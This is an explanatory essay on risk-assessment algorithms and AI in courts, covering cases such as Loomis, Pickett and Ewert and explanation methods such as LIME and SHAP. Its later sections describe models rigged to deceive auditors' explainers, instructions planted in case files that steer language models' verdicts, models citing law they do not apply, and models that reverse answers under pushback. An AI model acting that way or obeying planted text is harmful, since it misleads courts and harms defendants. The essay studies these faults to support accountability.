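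4. it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and the tool needs constant monitoring as populations change
5. its developers intended it for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court said that the warnings should change as new evidence appeared.

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought a judge who considers a risk tool should set out on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. The defendant could then challenge that reasoning, and an appeal court could review it. She also admitted that her court did not understand COMPAS. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, had offered to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had refused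 without giving a reason.

Her admission makes the warnings look less useful. In a comment on the case, also titled *State v. Loomis*, the Harvard Law Review gave three reasons to expect the warnings to fail. A judge reads that studies have raised "questions" but not how serious those questions are, and so doesn't know how far to discount the score. Most judges also lack the knowledge to evaluate the tool, and the secrecy keeps them from acquiring it. Finally, judges are under pressure to use risk scores, both from official endorsements and from their own psychology. People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, even if it is poor evidence, and a judge can be affected by this tendency, called anchoring, without noticing.

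The comment's predictions rest on general research about how people use numbers and algorithms, not on a study of Wisconsin judges reading the warnings. They still seem plausible, because a judge who sees "8 out of 10" and then reads the five warnings has no way of knowing whether to treat the 8 as a 7 or a 4.

There is a good defence of the ruling, though. Loomis's lawyer said he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, so a new hearing would probably have ended with the same six years. A judge without a score will still try to predict whether the defendant will reoffend, and her intuition is also hard to check. Lin and colleagues found that formulas were often better than people at ranking defendants by risk, so banning scores could easily make sentencing less accurate.

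This is a stronger defence of using scores than of keeping them secret. The court could have let judges use published formulas and excluded secret ones, which is one of the remedies the Harvard comment suggests. The defence also relies on the judge's later statement that COMPAS made no difference. He may have been right, but the score could have anchored his view of Loomis without his knowing it.

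### Secret and invented evidence

Loomis had compared his case to Gardner v. Florida (1977), in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on a presentence report that the defence had not seen in full. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the judge's findings gave no reason beyond customary practice for withholding the confidential part. That part was also missing from the appeal record, so Florida's highest court upheld the sentence without reading it. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the decision. Three justices held that Florida had denied Gardner due process by relying on information that he "had no opportunity to deny or explain".

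The Wisconsin court distinguished Gardner's case because he had never seen the information, whereas Loomis and his judge had the same copy of the COMPAS report. This distinction addresses unequal access, but the right at stake was to accurate information, and sharing the report did not show that the score was accurate. Gardner's judge could read the confidential pages and consider whether to believe them, while neither Loomis nor his judge could examine how COMPAS had turned 12 arrests into a high score. Gardner faced execution, however, and the justices in his case stressed that death is a different kind of punishment, so their reasoning may apply less strongly to a prison term.

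Courts have also dealt with unreliable material that everyone could see. In 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated the sentence of Gabriel Horcasitas, who was serving ten years for fatally shooting Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, Pelkey's family had used AI to make a video in which he appeared to address the court, speak of forgiveness and say that in another life he and Horcasitas could probably have been friends. The sentencing judge said he "loved that AI" and referred to Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness", but did not say whether the video had affected the sentence.

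The appeal judges found the video unreliable because it presented words imagined by Pelkey's sister as his own. The problem was the input rather than the model's opacity, since even a perfect account of how the software generated the face and voice would not have shown what Pelkey would have said. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer also argued that he had no meaningful chance to rebut the video, but that argument was weaker because his lawyer at the hearing hadn't objected. Still, a lawyer can easily explain to an appeal court what is wrong with attributing imagined words to a dead man. Explaining what is wrong with a score is much harder when the lawyer doesn't know how the company calculated it.

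### A tool that nobody had tested on people like him

Publishing a formula doesn't always give people enough information to challenge a score. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner in Canada, challenged five assessment tools that the prison service had not shown to be accurate for Indigenous people. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* explains that the results could affect a prisoner's security classification, parole and escorted absences. One of the tools was Static-99, whose scoring rules are public. Ewert could have calculated his score correctly and still not known whether it meant the same for an Indigenous prisoner as for anyone else. To find out, he would have needed the later records of many Indigenous prisoners.

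A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the majority treated the results of psychological risk assessment tools as such information. The service had long known that the tools might be culturally biased but had done nothing to check them, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological risk assessment tools* (2018). The court declared that the service had broken the law.

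Ewert won because the service had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether his scores were right. He didn't have to prove that they were wrong. It seems much better to make the service do this work, since it has the records and can pay statisticians. Wisconsin also had no local validation study of COMPAS when it sentenced Loomis, but its supreme court responded by telling judges so. The rulings differed partly because Ewert could rely on a specific statute, while Loomis relied on the constitution. Ewert's victory was limited, since a declaration that the service had broken the law did not by itself give him a new score or a parole hearing.

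### Trade secrets and protective orders

Companies that sell these tools usually defend secrecy by arguing that a rival who saw how a product worked could copy it cheaply. The fullest judicial answer to this argument is *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a DNA evidence case decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey.

Police arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had run. The DNA on the gun was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of the DNA. The trial judge had to decide whether the method was accepted widely enough among scientists for a jury to hear about it. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, the instructions that programmers write, so their expert could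 test whether the program did what the company claimed.

Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that the code was valuable because competitors hadn't seen it. He also thought the defence didn't need the code, since more than thirty validation studies already supported the program. The company offered to let an expert look at the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, but the expert would automatically owe $1,000,000 if anything leaked. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years.

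The appeal judges ordered disclosure under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and how they may use it. They reasoned that trade secrecy exists to stop competitors from stealing ideas, not to keep relevant evidence from a defendant. Courts routinely use protective orders when companies sue each other over software. The judges found no case that imposed an automatic financial penalty like the one Cybergenetics wanted. A federal court in California that handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes had a model order with no such penalty.

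Pickett still had to show that he needed the code. The court told trial judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific the request is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything else particular to the case. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, had explained in detail what he wanted to examine and why he needed to run the program as well as read its code.

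The judges also had evidence that secrecy can hide serious faults. New York City had used a DNA program called the Forensic Statistical Tool in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code, reviewers found an undocumented step that dropped some of the data from the calculation, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Validation studies had not revealed it. The opinion also discusses errors in a rival program, STRmix, although STRmix (2021) disputed some of what the briefs in the case had said about its software. The court acknowledged that testing, not code review, had first revealed the STRmix errors. The two examples support Adams's request to both test the software and read its code.

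Perlin was an author of six of the seven validation studies in peer-reviewed journals, and none of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the method. Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code, but the judges found that many of them had simply relied on one another and on Perlin's evidence.

The ruling covers new DNA software at a hearing about whether a jury may hear the evidence, so it doesn't give defendants a right to see the formula for COMPAS. Prosecutors don't usually have to get a risk score through such a hearing before a sentencing judge sees it. But the court's reasoning carries over quite well. TrueAllele produces a likelihood ratio, which can't be checked against a true value the way a breath test can be checked against a blood test, and the court thought this made access to the code more important. No one can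 look up a defendant's true percentage risk either. An agency can check calibration across thousands of people, but a jailed defendant can't.

Disclosure should also be easier for a risk score, because the defence would mainly need the weights, the scoring key, the comparison group and the version. An expert could test these far faster than 170,000 lines of code. The company could reply that a few numbers are also easier to remember and leak. A protective order can prevent most of that risk by excluding anyone who works for a competitor, as Pickett's lawyers proposed. If free formulas predict reoffending just as well, as Rudin argues, a competitor would also have little reason to steal the company's formula.

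Protective orders can limit who benefits when an error is found. Pickett's proposed order allowed his lawyers to use the material only for his own defence. Under similar terms, an expert who found a wrong weight might need the judge's permission before warning other defendants scored by the same formula. The EU Court of Justice's approach in Dun & Bradstreet, which lets a regulator or court examine the secret, could help if the regulator then acted for everyone affected.

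If a judge used a language model, the most useful material for a defence expert would be the exact question the judge typed, the documents she supplied, the answer and a way to run the same version again. The expert could do little with the model's billions of weights. The main obstacle may be that nobody kept those records or that version of the model.

### A challenge outside the court's review

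A prisoner's challenge can also fail because no court will consider it. Jose Rodriguez, who is not the Rodriguez from New York, was serving a life sentence in Massachusetts for a rape he committed at 16. After his fourth parole hearing, in 2019, the board again refused to release him. It had considered a risk and needs assessment made with the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI). Rodriguez argued that this was the wrong tool for someone who had offended as a juvenile. The *Appellant Rodriguez Brief* (2022) also argued that the board gave prisoners only heavily redacted summaries of the results, and that this prevented them from challenging their scores.

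The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a brief supporting Rodriguez. According to EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022), the parole board had not said why the tool rated him as high-risk or whether anyone had tested its accuracy for people imprisoned when young. EPIC says the board based its refusals of parole on the tool, but the record does not establish that. The board's written decision mentioned the assessment but gave other reasons, including his history of sexual assaults and his repeated failures before he completed treatment. An expert had concluded that Rodriguez was not a significant risk for another sexual offence, largely because of his age. Nobody outside the board could tell how heavily it had weighed the score against that opinion.

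In *Jose Rodriguez vs. Massachusetts Parole Board* (2022), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the board's refusal of parole without deciding whether the LS/CMI was a suitable tool. The court held that it could review only whether the board had considered factors related to Rodriguez's youth at the time of the crime, and found that the board had. The objection to the LS/CMI fell outside that review. The court also held that the board's explanation satisfied the state's parole statute, "if only barely", and that prisoners in Massachusetts have no federal due process rights in parole applications.

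Pickett's lawyers could ask a judge for the code because the judge had to decide whether TrueAllele was reliable. The judges in Rodriguez's case did not have to decide whether the LS/CMI was reliable, so even a full copy of its scoring rules might not have helped him there. They also ruled that someone in his position is entitled to judicial review of only one refusal of parole. If the board uses the same tool at his next hearing, he will ordinarily be unable to challenge that in court.

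## Whether explanations of a risk score are faithful

An agency that won't disclose the formula behind a risk score may instead offer the defendant an explanation of the score. This is usually a post hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the model has produced the score. Its value to the defendant depends largely on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what determined the score.

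Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation sounds to its reader. Suppose a probation officer tells the invented defendant that he is a "medium" risk because of his four convictions. A judge would find this plausible whether or not it was true. Suppose the officer says instead that the defendant's score would have been 41.3% if he had been 35. A judge who thinks of youth as a reason for leniency might find that odd, but the explanation is faithful because the formula gives exactly that score. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the most harmful, because nobody has a reason to question them and the defendant may spend his few minutes in court disputing the wrong fact.

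Anyone can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful requires comparing it with the model. That comparison is easy with the invented formula and much harder with a real opaque model.

### Fitting a simple formula around one person

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of a single case. The approximation is called a surrogate. To explain a defendant's score, an analyst would:

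1. make thousands of artificial copies of him, each with some of the facts changed
2. run the model on every copy and record the results
3. give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real defendant
4. find the simple linear formula that best fits the weighted results
5. report that formula's coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

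Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x′ is an artificial copy, π(x′) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the surrogate simple. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual weight as e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real person and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as an identical one, and a copy twice as far away counts about 2%.

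For people similar to the invented defendant, the surrogate would add about 5 percentage points for each conviction and 12 for drug misuse, and subtract about 0.75 for each year of age. The formula itself gives nearly the same changes if the defendant has a fifth conviction or no drug misuse. But the surrogate works only for people like him. For a man with 16 convictions who is otherwise the same, it would give a probability of about 109%, while the formula gives 91.3%.

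### Dividing the score among the facts

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, compares the defendant with an average person and divides the difference between their scores among the facts. It uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which was designed for sharing a payment fairly among people who earned it together. For fact i out of n facts, the contribution is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

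The sum runs over every group S of the other facts, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of facts in the group. The term v(S) is the model's result when the facts in S are the defendant's own and the rest are average. The second bracket is therefore the change in the result when fact i switches from average to the defendant's own value. The first bracket is a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

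Suppose the average person has two prior convictions, is 35, and comes from a population in which 40% misuse drugs. The baseline total is:

z = −1.5 + (0.2 × 2) − 0.03 × (35 − 30) + (0.5 × 0.4) = −1.05

To find how much the defendant's convictions contribute, the analyst changes the number of convictions from two to four in four situations: with age and drug misuse both average, with only age set to his own value, with only drug misuse set to his, and with both set to his. The contribution is the weighted average of the four changes in z, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Because the formula adds its terms, z rises by 0.4 every time, so the contribution is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.3 for being ten years younger than average and 0.3 for drug misuse. Adding all three to −1.05 gives −0.05, his actual total.

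The weights matter more if the analyst explains the probability instead of z. Switching the convictions first, while everything else is average, adds 8.4 percentage points, but switching them last adds 9.8. SHAP averages over the possible orders and gives the convictions about 9 points and the other two facts about 7 each. Together, these contributions account for the difference between the average person's 25.9% and the defendant's 48.8%.

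These contributions depend on the comparison group. If the analyst compared the defendant with prisoners who had six convictions on average, his four convictions would contribute −0.4 instead of 0.4. One officer could tell him that his record raised his score and another that it lowered it, and both would be right. Such an explanation is hard to use unless it states the comparison group.

The number of possible combinations doubles with each added fact. Three facts give eight combinations, but the 28 facts that seem to feed the COMPAS violence score would give more than 268 million. According to *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023), SHAP in practice works much like LIME. It runs the model on a sample of altered cases and fits a linear model to the results, using weights based on game theory.

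### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different result. The analyst chooses that different result, decides which facts may change, and searches for the smallest change that produces it.

The invented defendant would have been "high" with one more conviction, or if he had been 23. To be "low", he needs a total below about −0.85, and there are several ways to get there:

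- no convictions (29.9%)
- no drug misuse and two fewer convictions (27.9%)
- no drug misuse and ten more years of age (29.9%)
- twenty-seven more years of age (29.7%).

All four statements are true, but the formula doesn't determine which is the "smallest", so someone has to decide. Rudin raises this as an objection to relying on counterfactuals. She argues that the best explanation for a loan applicant describes the change that is easiest for that person to make, but that the lender rarely knows which change that is. The applicant may not know either until they have tried.

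Her objection is weaker if the defendant only wants to check his record for mistakes, as he could with the kind of explanation suggested in Dun & Bradstreet. It is stronger at a later parole hearing, when he may want to know how to lower his risk. His drug use is the only fact in this formula that he can do something about, and giving up drugs would leave him at "medium".

### Three answers to the same question

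If the defendant asks which fact mattered most, each method suggests a different answer. In the SHAP calculation, his convictions contributed most, at 0.4 compared with 0.3 for each of the others. In the LIME surrogate, drug misuse has the largest coefficient, partly because that coefficient covers all of his drug misuse, while the one for convictions covers only a single conviction. The counterfactuals draw attention to his age and the number of his convictions, because a small change in either would change his label to "high", while removing his drug misuse wouldn't change it.

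All of these answers are correct, because the methods measure different things: how he differs from an average person, how a change would affect his probability, and what would change his rating. An agency that could choose among the methods could present the explanation that suited it best. A rule that only requires "an explanation" would allow this, so the rule should also specify the method and the comparison.

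### When the method has to guess

The SHAP figures for z and the counterfactuals are exact because the invented formula is known. The SHAP figures are also simple because the formula adds its terms. With an opaque model, the analyst sees only the inputs and outputs and has to infer the rest.

Suppose a hidden model adds 0.6 to the total only for people under 26 who misuse drugs. When SHAP compares such a defendant with a 35-year-old who doesn't misuse drugs, it splits the 0.6 equally, attributing 0.3 to his age and 0.3 to his drug misuse. He might conclude that giving up drugs would lower his total by 0.3, when in fact it would lower it by the full 0.6. The split is correct by SHAP's own rule, but it doesn't show that the 0.6 depends on both facts together.

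The artificial copies cause another problem. When a method alters facts without regard to how they occur together, it can create people who don't exist, such as an 18-year-old with thirty convictions. Nobody fitted or tested the model on such people, so its outputs for them may be close to meaningless. Saito and colleagues plotted LIME's artificial copies against the real people in the COMPAS data. The copies formed a compact cluster, while the real data had a long tail that most of the copies didn't reach. The explanation of a real defendant's score may therefore depend heavily on how the model scores people who don't exist.

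The choice of explanation method seems to matter more for some data than for others. Carmichael and Scheirer applied LIME and SHAP to simple rules that used only one fact out of many, so they knew the right answer, and scored each method on whether it ranked that fact above the others. LIME did clearly better than SHAP for a rule about violent crime in American communities (0.21 against 0.08), but the two were almost equal for a rule applied to the COMPAS data (0.31 and 0.29). The differences are more informative than the levels, because even a perfect ranking would score well below 1 when a rule uses so few facts. The scores are averages, so they don't show how often the two methods would give the same defendant different explanations.

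### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues more generally that if an explanation matched a black box in every case, it would be the same model in a simpler form, and the court could use it instead of the original. So if a court needs the black box, any explanation of it must be wrong in some cases. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Among a thousand defendants, about a hundred would receive an explanation that didn't match their own result, and nobody would know which ones. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such explanations or the model behind them.

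A surrogate model can match the original model's scores perfectly and still explain them wrongly, because the two models can use different facts. If nearly all the young defendants in a county lived in one district, a surrogate could replace age with address and still predict the scores very well. A defendant would then hear that his score was high because of where he lived, although the original model had never used his address.

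An explanation can also be true and still leave out nearly everything. Rudin gives an example from image classification, where explanations often highlight the parts of a picture that the classifier relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the highlighted picture explaining "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one explaining "transverse flute". A risk score could come with an equally uninformative explanation, such as "The score is based on your age, your record and your drug use", which would be true of every defendant, whether their score was low or high.

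A defender of these methods can answer that an explanation doesn't have to replace the whole model. "Without drug misuse, your score would have been 36.6%" is a complete and accurate statement about one defendant, even though it leaves out a lot about the model. The agency can check it by running the model once more. Rudin describes models with hundreds of rules where a single rule is enough to explain one person's result exactly. Those models are already readable, but they show that a short explanation of a large model can be accurate. Her argument works well against surrogates, which are meant to imitate the model, but less well against counterfactuals, which report individual results.

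An analyst can run both the surrogate and the model on this defendant, and the agency can withhold the explanation if their results differ. That deals with the hundred mismatched cases implied by the 90% figure, but agreement on the result still doesn't show that the surrogate used the same facts. I think this is the more serious part of her argument.

Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. An agency could easily make this change. An auditor could still use a trend to decide where to look, and a defendant would be less likely to mistake it for an account of his own score. For scores calculated from tables of facts, she would go further and use an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation.

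### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

The best-known dispute about what an outside model can show concerns race and COMPAS. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* described a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants from Broward County. The regression used race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person later reoffended to predict whether COMPAS would rate them "medium" or "high" instead of "low". Being black had a coefficient of 0.477, and ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

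The 45% figure applies to a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend. The regression puts his chance of a higher score at 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black, which is 45% higher. With four prior offences, the chances are 38.9% and 50.7%, and the relative difference falls to 30%.

Rudin treats this regression, which used race, as an explanation of COMPAS, and says ProPublica wrongly concluded from it that COMPAS also used race. ProPublica presented the regression as a test for racial disparity and reported in its main article that race was not one of the 137 questions. But ProPublica's wording made it easy to think that COMPAS used race, because "controlling for" age and criminal record suggests that only race is left to account for the difference.

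That would follow only if the regression had captured the effects of age and record correctly. Rudin and colleagues object that it assumed a straight-line effect of age. This doesn't quite fit ProPublica's published table, which sorts people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), but the bands have a similar weakness. Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone makes a 25-year-old's raw score about 0.8 higher than a 45-year-old's, yet ProPublica's regression treats the two as the same age. Black defendants in the data were younger on average. If they were also younger within each band, some of the effect of age would show up in the regression as an effect of race.

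Rudin and colleagues then tried to predict what remained of the general score after removing their estimate of the age effect. Their best method had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They could imitate COMPAS almost as well without race as with it, so a good imitation that uses race doesn't show that COMPAS does. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased.

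The conclusion about weak dependence is uncertain, and Rudin and colleagues admit that only the designers of COMPAS could verify it. They lacked the answers about work, education and drugs, which they expected to be closely related to race. Even if race is not an input, black defendants can receive higher scores because of questions about how hard it is to find a well-paid job.

The reconstruction of COMPAS in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* ran into the same problem that the researchers had found in ProPublica's. They first found surprisingly little connection between the general score and criminal history, but they had counted charges, and Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the connection looked somewhat clearer. Northpointe also said that the equation in its practitioners' guide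 was an informal description that left out how the formula transforms variables such as age. The researchers, though careful, had therefore been working from the wrong input and an incomplete equation. They found the weakness in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

None of this settles whether COMPAS is fair. ProPublica also reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a "medium" or "high" score. This comparison uses only scores and outcomes, so it doesn't depend on any theory of how COMPAS works. Rudin and colleagues object that it ignores differences in age and criminal record, and that a model using only age would look just as unfair by this measure. Their objection affects how to interpret the difference but doesn't remove it. To find out whether a tool's mistakes fall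 more heavily on one group, counting them is more reliable than trying to infer the tool's formula.

### Models built to mislead an explainer

ProPublica and its critics studied scores that nobody had manipulated to mislead them. But someone can build a model that treats real defendants one way while producing a harmless explanation for auditors.

Carmichael and Scheirer developed a defence against this for LIME and SHAP. The auditor first collects records of realistic people, independently of the company under audit. For each case that the auditor runs, real or artificial, the defence finds the 15 most similar people in those records and checks whether the model gave them the same answer. A model that has not been rigged should be roughly as consistent on artificial cases as on real ones, so a large gap suggests rigging. The auditor can then replace the artificial cases that got suspicious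 answers with new ones and run LIME or SHAP again on the resulting set.

They tested the defence on ProPublica's COMPAS data, German credit records and data about American communities. For the COMPAS data, they built deceptive models that rated real defendants "high" solely because they were African American. These were test models, so the results are not evidence that COMPAS itself hides anything. With LIME, the gap was 0.11 for an honest model and 0.30 for the deceptive ones. With SHAP, it was −0.02 for the honest model and 0.20 and 0.25 for the deceptive ones. After the auditor's repair, LIME ranked the facts in the COMPAS data about as accurately as it had for the honest model.

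The defence caught every deceptive model in the three datasets without flagging an honest one, but for LIME this required a cut-off between 0.11 and 0.12. The honest model on the COMPAS data scored 0.11, and the deceptive models on the communities data scored only 0.12. An auditor would have trouble choosing so precise a cut-off for a new tool. With SHAP, any cut-off from 0 to 0.12 worked, which is a good reason to prefer it for this purpose.

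Saito and colleagues tried a different defence, making LIME's artificial people more realistic so that a model can't easily tell them from real ones. On the COMPAS data, ordinary LIME never named race as the most important fact in a deceptive model that relied on race alone. The improved version did so in more than 99% of cases, or 83% to 84% when the deceiver had adapted to the defence. It did much worse on other data. On the German credit data, it ranked the fact the model secretly relied on first in about 61% of cases, or 17% to 29% when the deceiver had adapted. On the communities data, it did so in no more than about 7% of cases, although one version usually ranked the hidden fact in the top ten. A court that had seen only the COMPAS results would trust the method far too much.

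Both groups tested models that relied entirely on one sensitive fact. A model that added a little to the scores of black defendants and otherwise behaved normally would probably be harder to catch. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a company that deceives auditors only now and then, but they cite other research suggesting that occasional manipulation is hard to detect. They also warn that realistic records can be expensive to collect, and that a burst of unusual requests may alert the company to the audit.

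They suggest that even an explainer which nobody fully trusts can help to expose a misbehaving model. This seems right when the gap is large, which gives an auditor good grounds to demand the model itself. A small gap doesn't clear the model, because the deception may have been subtle or absent on the day of the test. The auditor also has to be able to run the model thousands of times. As Rudin points out, outsiders may not be able to run a proprietary tool like COMPAS at all, and the company they want to check decides whether they can.

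## Reasons written by language models

Unlike a risk formula, a language model can write its own explanation. If it sentences the invented defendant to three years and discusses his record in the style of a careful judgment, the court still has no evidence that any of the stated reasons led to that sentence.

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This looks more promising than a post hoc explanation, because text written before the answer can influence it. But a model asked for a prison sentence might have answered "three years" whatever its earlier text contained. Researchers can't tell by reading the text, so they have to change something, such as the reasoning itself, and see whether the answer changes.

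### Changing the law and keeping the facts

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether models apply the law they cite. They told seven models with public weights to reason step by step, name the legal authority they relied on and give a verdict. Then they kept the facts of each case but replaced the authority in the question with an unrelated one. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without his consent. These facts clearly raise Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applied the two articles would probably find a violation of Article 8 only.

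The researchers used four kinds of legal material. For human rights cases from Strasbourg, they swapped the article. For US Supreme Court cases, they swapped the area of law in the yes-or-no question, which is an "authority" only in a loose sense. For confidentiality agreements, they swapped the obligation that the contract might contain. For excerpts from US judgments, the model had to pick the missing holding (the legal point that the court decided) from five options. Here the researchers kept the question the same and replaced only the name of the cited precedent, with "Doe v. Roe".

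The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and the material. These rates are not very impressive, because the instructions required the models to name an authority and most did so by repeating the question in their opening sentence. Their verdicts depended on the authority much less reliably. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the models.

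| Material | What changed | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where the right answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg cases | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court cases | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One obligation to another | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| US holdings | Name of the precedent | 0.0–21.7% | – |

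The figures for all cases are hard to interpret because two authorities can correctly lead to the same verdict. If the state violated neither article, the right answer is "no violation" both times. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the right answers differ, for instance because the Strasbourg court had found a violation of one article but not the other. A model that applied the law correctly would change its verdict in every one of these cases, since giving the same answer twice means that one answer is wrong. On the Strasbourg material, the best model changed its verdict in 53.3% of them and the worst in 21.4%.

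This is the strongest evidence in the paper, and because of it a court should not treat a correctly cited article as proof that the model applied it. It doesn't fully distinguish a model that ignored Article 3 from one that considered it but misunderstood it, because neither would change its verdict. A changed verdict is weak evidence too, because 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts on the Strasbourg cases changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

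The results for the US holdings look the worst but are probably the least worrying, because the rest of the excerpt stayed the same and a lawyer could often choose the right holding from it without knowing the precedent's name.

The researchers also tried to find when each model's verdict became fixed. They converted the model's internal state at the end of each sentence into a provisional answer and looked for the point after which that answer stayed the same. The models always named the authority before that point, but on the Strasbourg cases they named it again at or after that point in only 20% to 70% of answers. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the models first name the law as a formality and then decide mostly on the facts. This is plausible but far from proven, since a model can use an article without repeating its name.

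Neither size nor legal training solved the problem. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), changed its verdict in 40.0% of all the Strasbourg cases, within the range of the smaller models. Its figure for the Supreme Court cases was 76.7%, the highest in the study, but the researchers did not run it on the other two kinds of material. A model trained for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general ones, although the researchers had to reconstruct it from incomplete public files.

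Most of these percentages come from only 30 cases per model, and the confidentiality agreements gave at most 12 cases where the right answers differed. For the model that changed its verdict in 58.6% of the Strasbourg cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.4% to 75.9%. The samples are too small to rank the models reliably. The models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the commercial chatbots that judges are most likely to use are probably much larger. Those might do better, but a court would need test results before assuming so.

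### Instructions hidden in a case file

A language model receives both its instructions and the case documents as text, and it can process part of a document as an instruction. Somebody who files a document could therefore plant an instruction to reach a particular verdict. Unlike somebody building in a backdoor, they wouldn't need access to the model. A judge who relies on a summary of a long file might never see the planted text.

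Sadhu and colleagues tested this on five models with the Strasbourg cases. The models gave the planted verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. That range overstates the effect, because it includes cases where the model would have reached the same verdict without the instruction. The verdict differed from the model's earlier one in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases.

The paper bases its main claim on the higher figures, but the lower ones are more useful to a court because they estimate how many outcomes the instruction changed. Even the lower figures are alarming, since a dishonest party who could change one verdict in five would have a strong incentive to try. The opinion could still discuss the right article fluently, so a judge who read only the opinion might not notice anything wrong.

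### Better advocates and the order of arguments

An honest argument can also sway a model. Suttle and Lillis used fifteen split appeal decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments. Twenty judges then chose between arguments by two different advocates. The judges were different models, or the same model with more or less time to reason.

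The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each would win about half the time, so they measured how far the results departed from that:

persuadability = |wins by advocate A − wins by advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocates did equally well, and 0.5 means one of them won every trial.

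Every judge was persuadable. The scores imply that, averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the gap between the advocates was widest, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. If a court used the judge at the top of that range, a party with a much weaker lawyer would lose about nine times in ten, whichever side of the case they were on.

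A low score isn't necessarily good, because a judge that chose at random would also score close to 0. To tell independent judgment from confusion, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide the cases without any arguments, then showed it an argument only for the side it had rejected. GPT-5.1, one of the large commercial models, changed its decision in at most 19% of these tests. Some small models that had looked hard to persuade changed theirs in more than 80%. Their low scores probably meant that they couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was better.

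In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger allowance for reasoning, switched its decision in 11% of trials when it was given only the facts and the opposing argument. When it was also given its own earlier decision, as in an ordinary conversation, it switched in 55%. A judge who questioned such a model's first answer could easily get the opposite answer, with a new set of reasons to support it.

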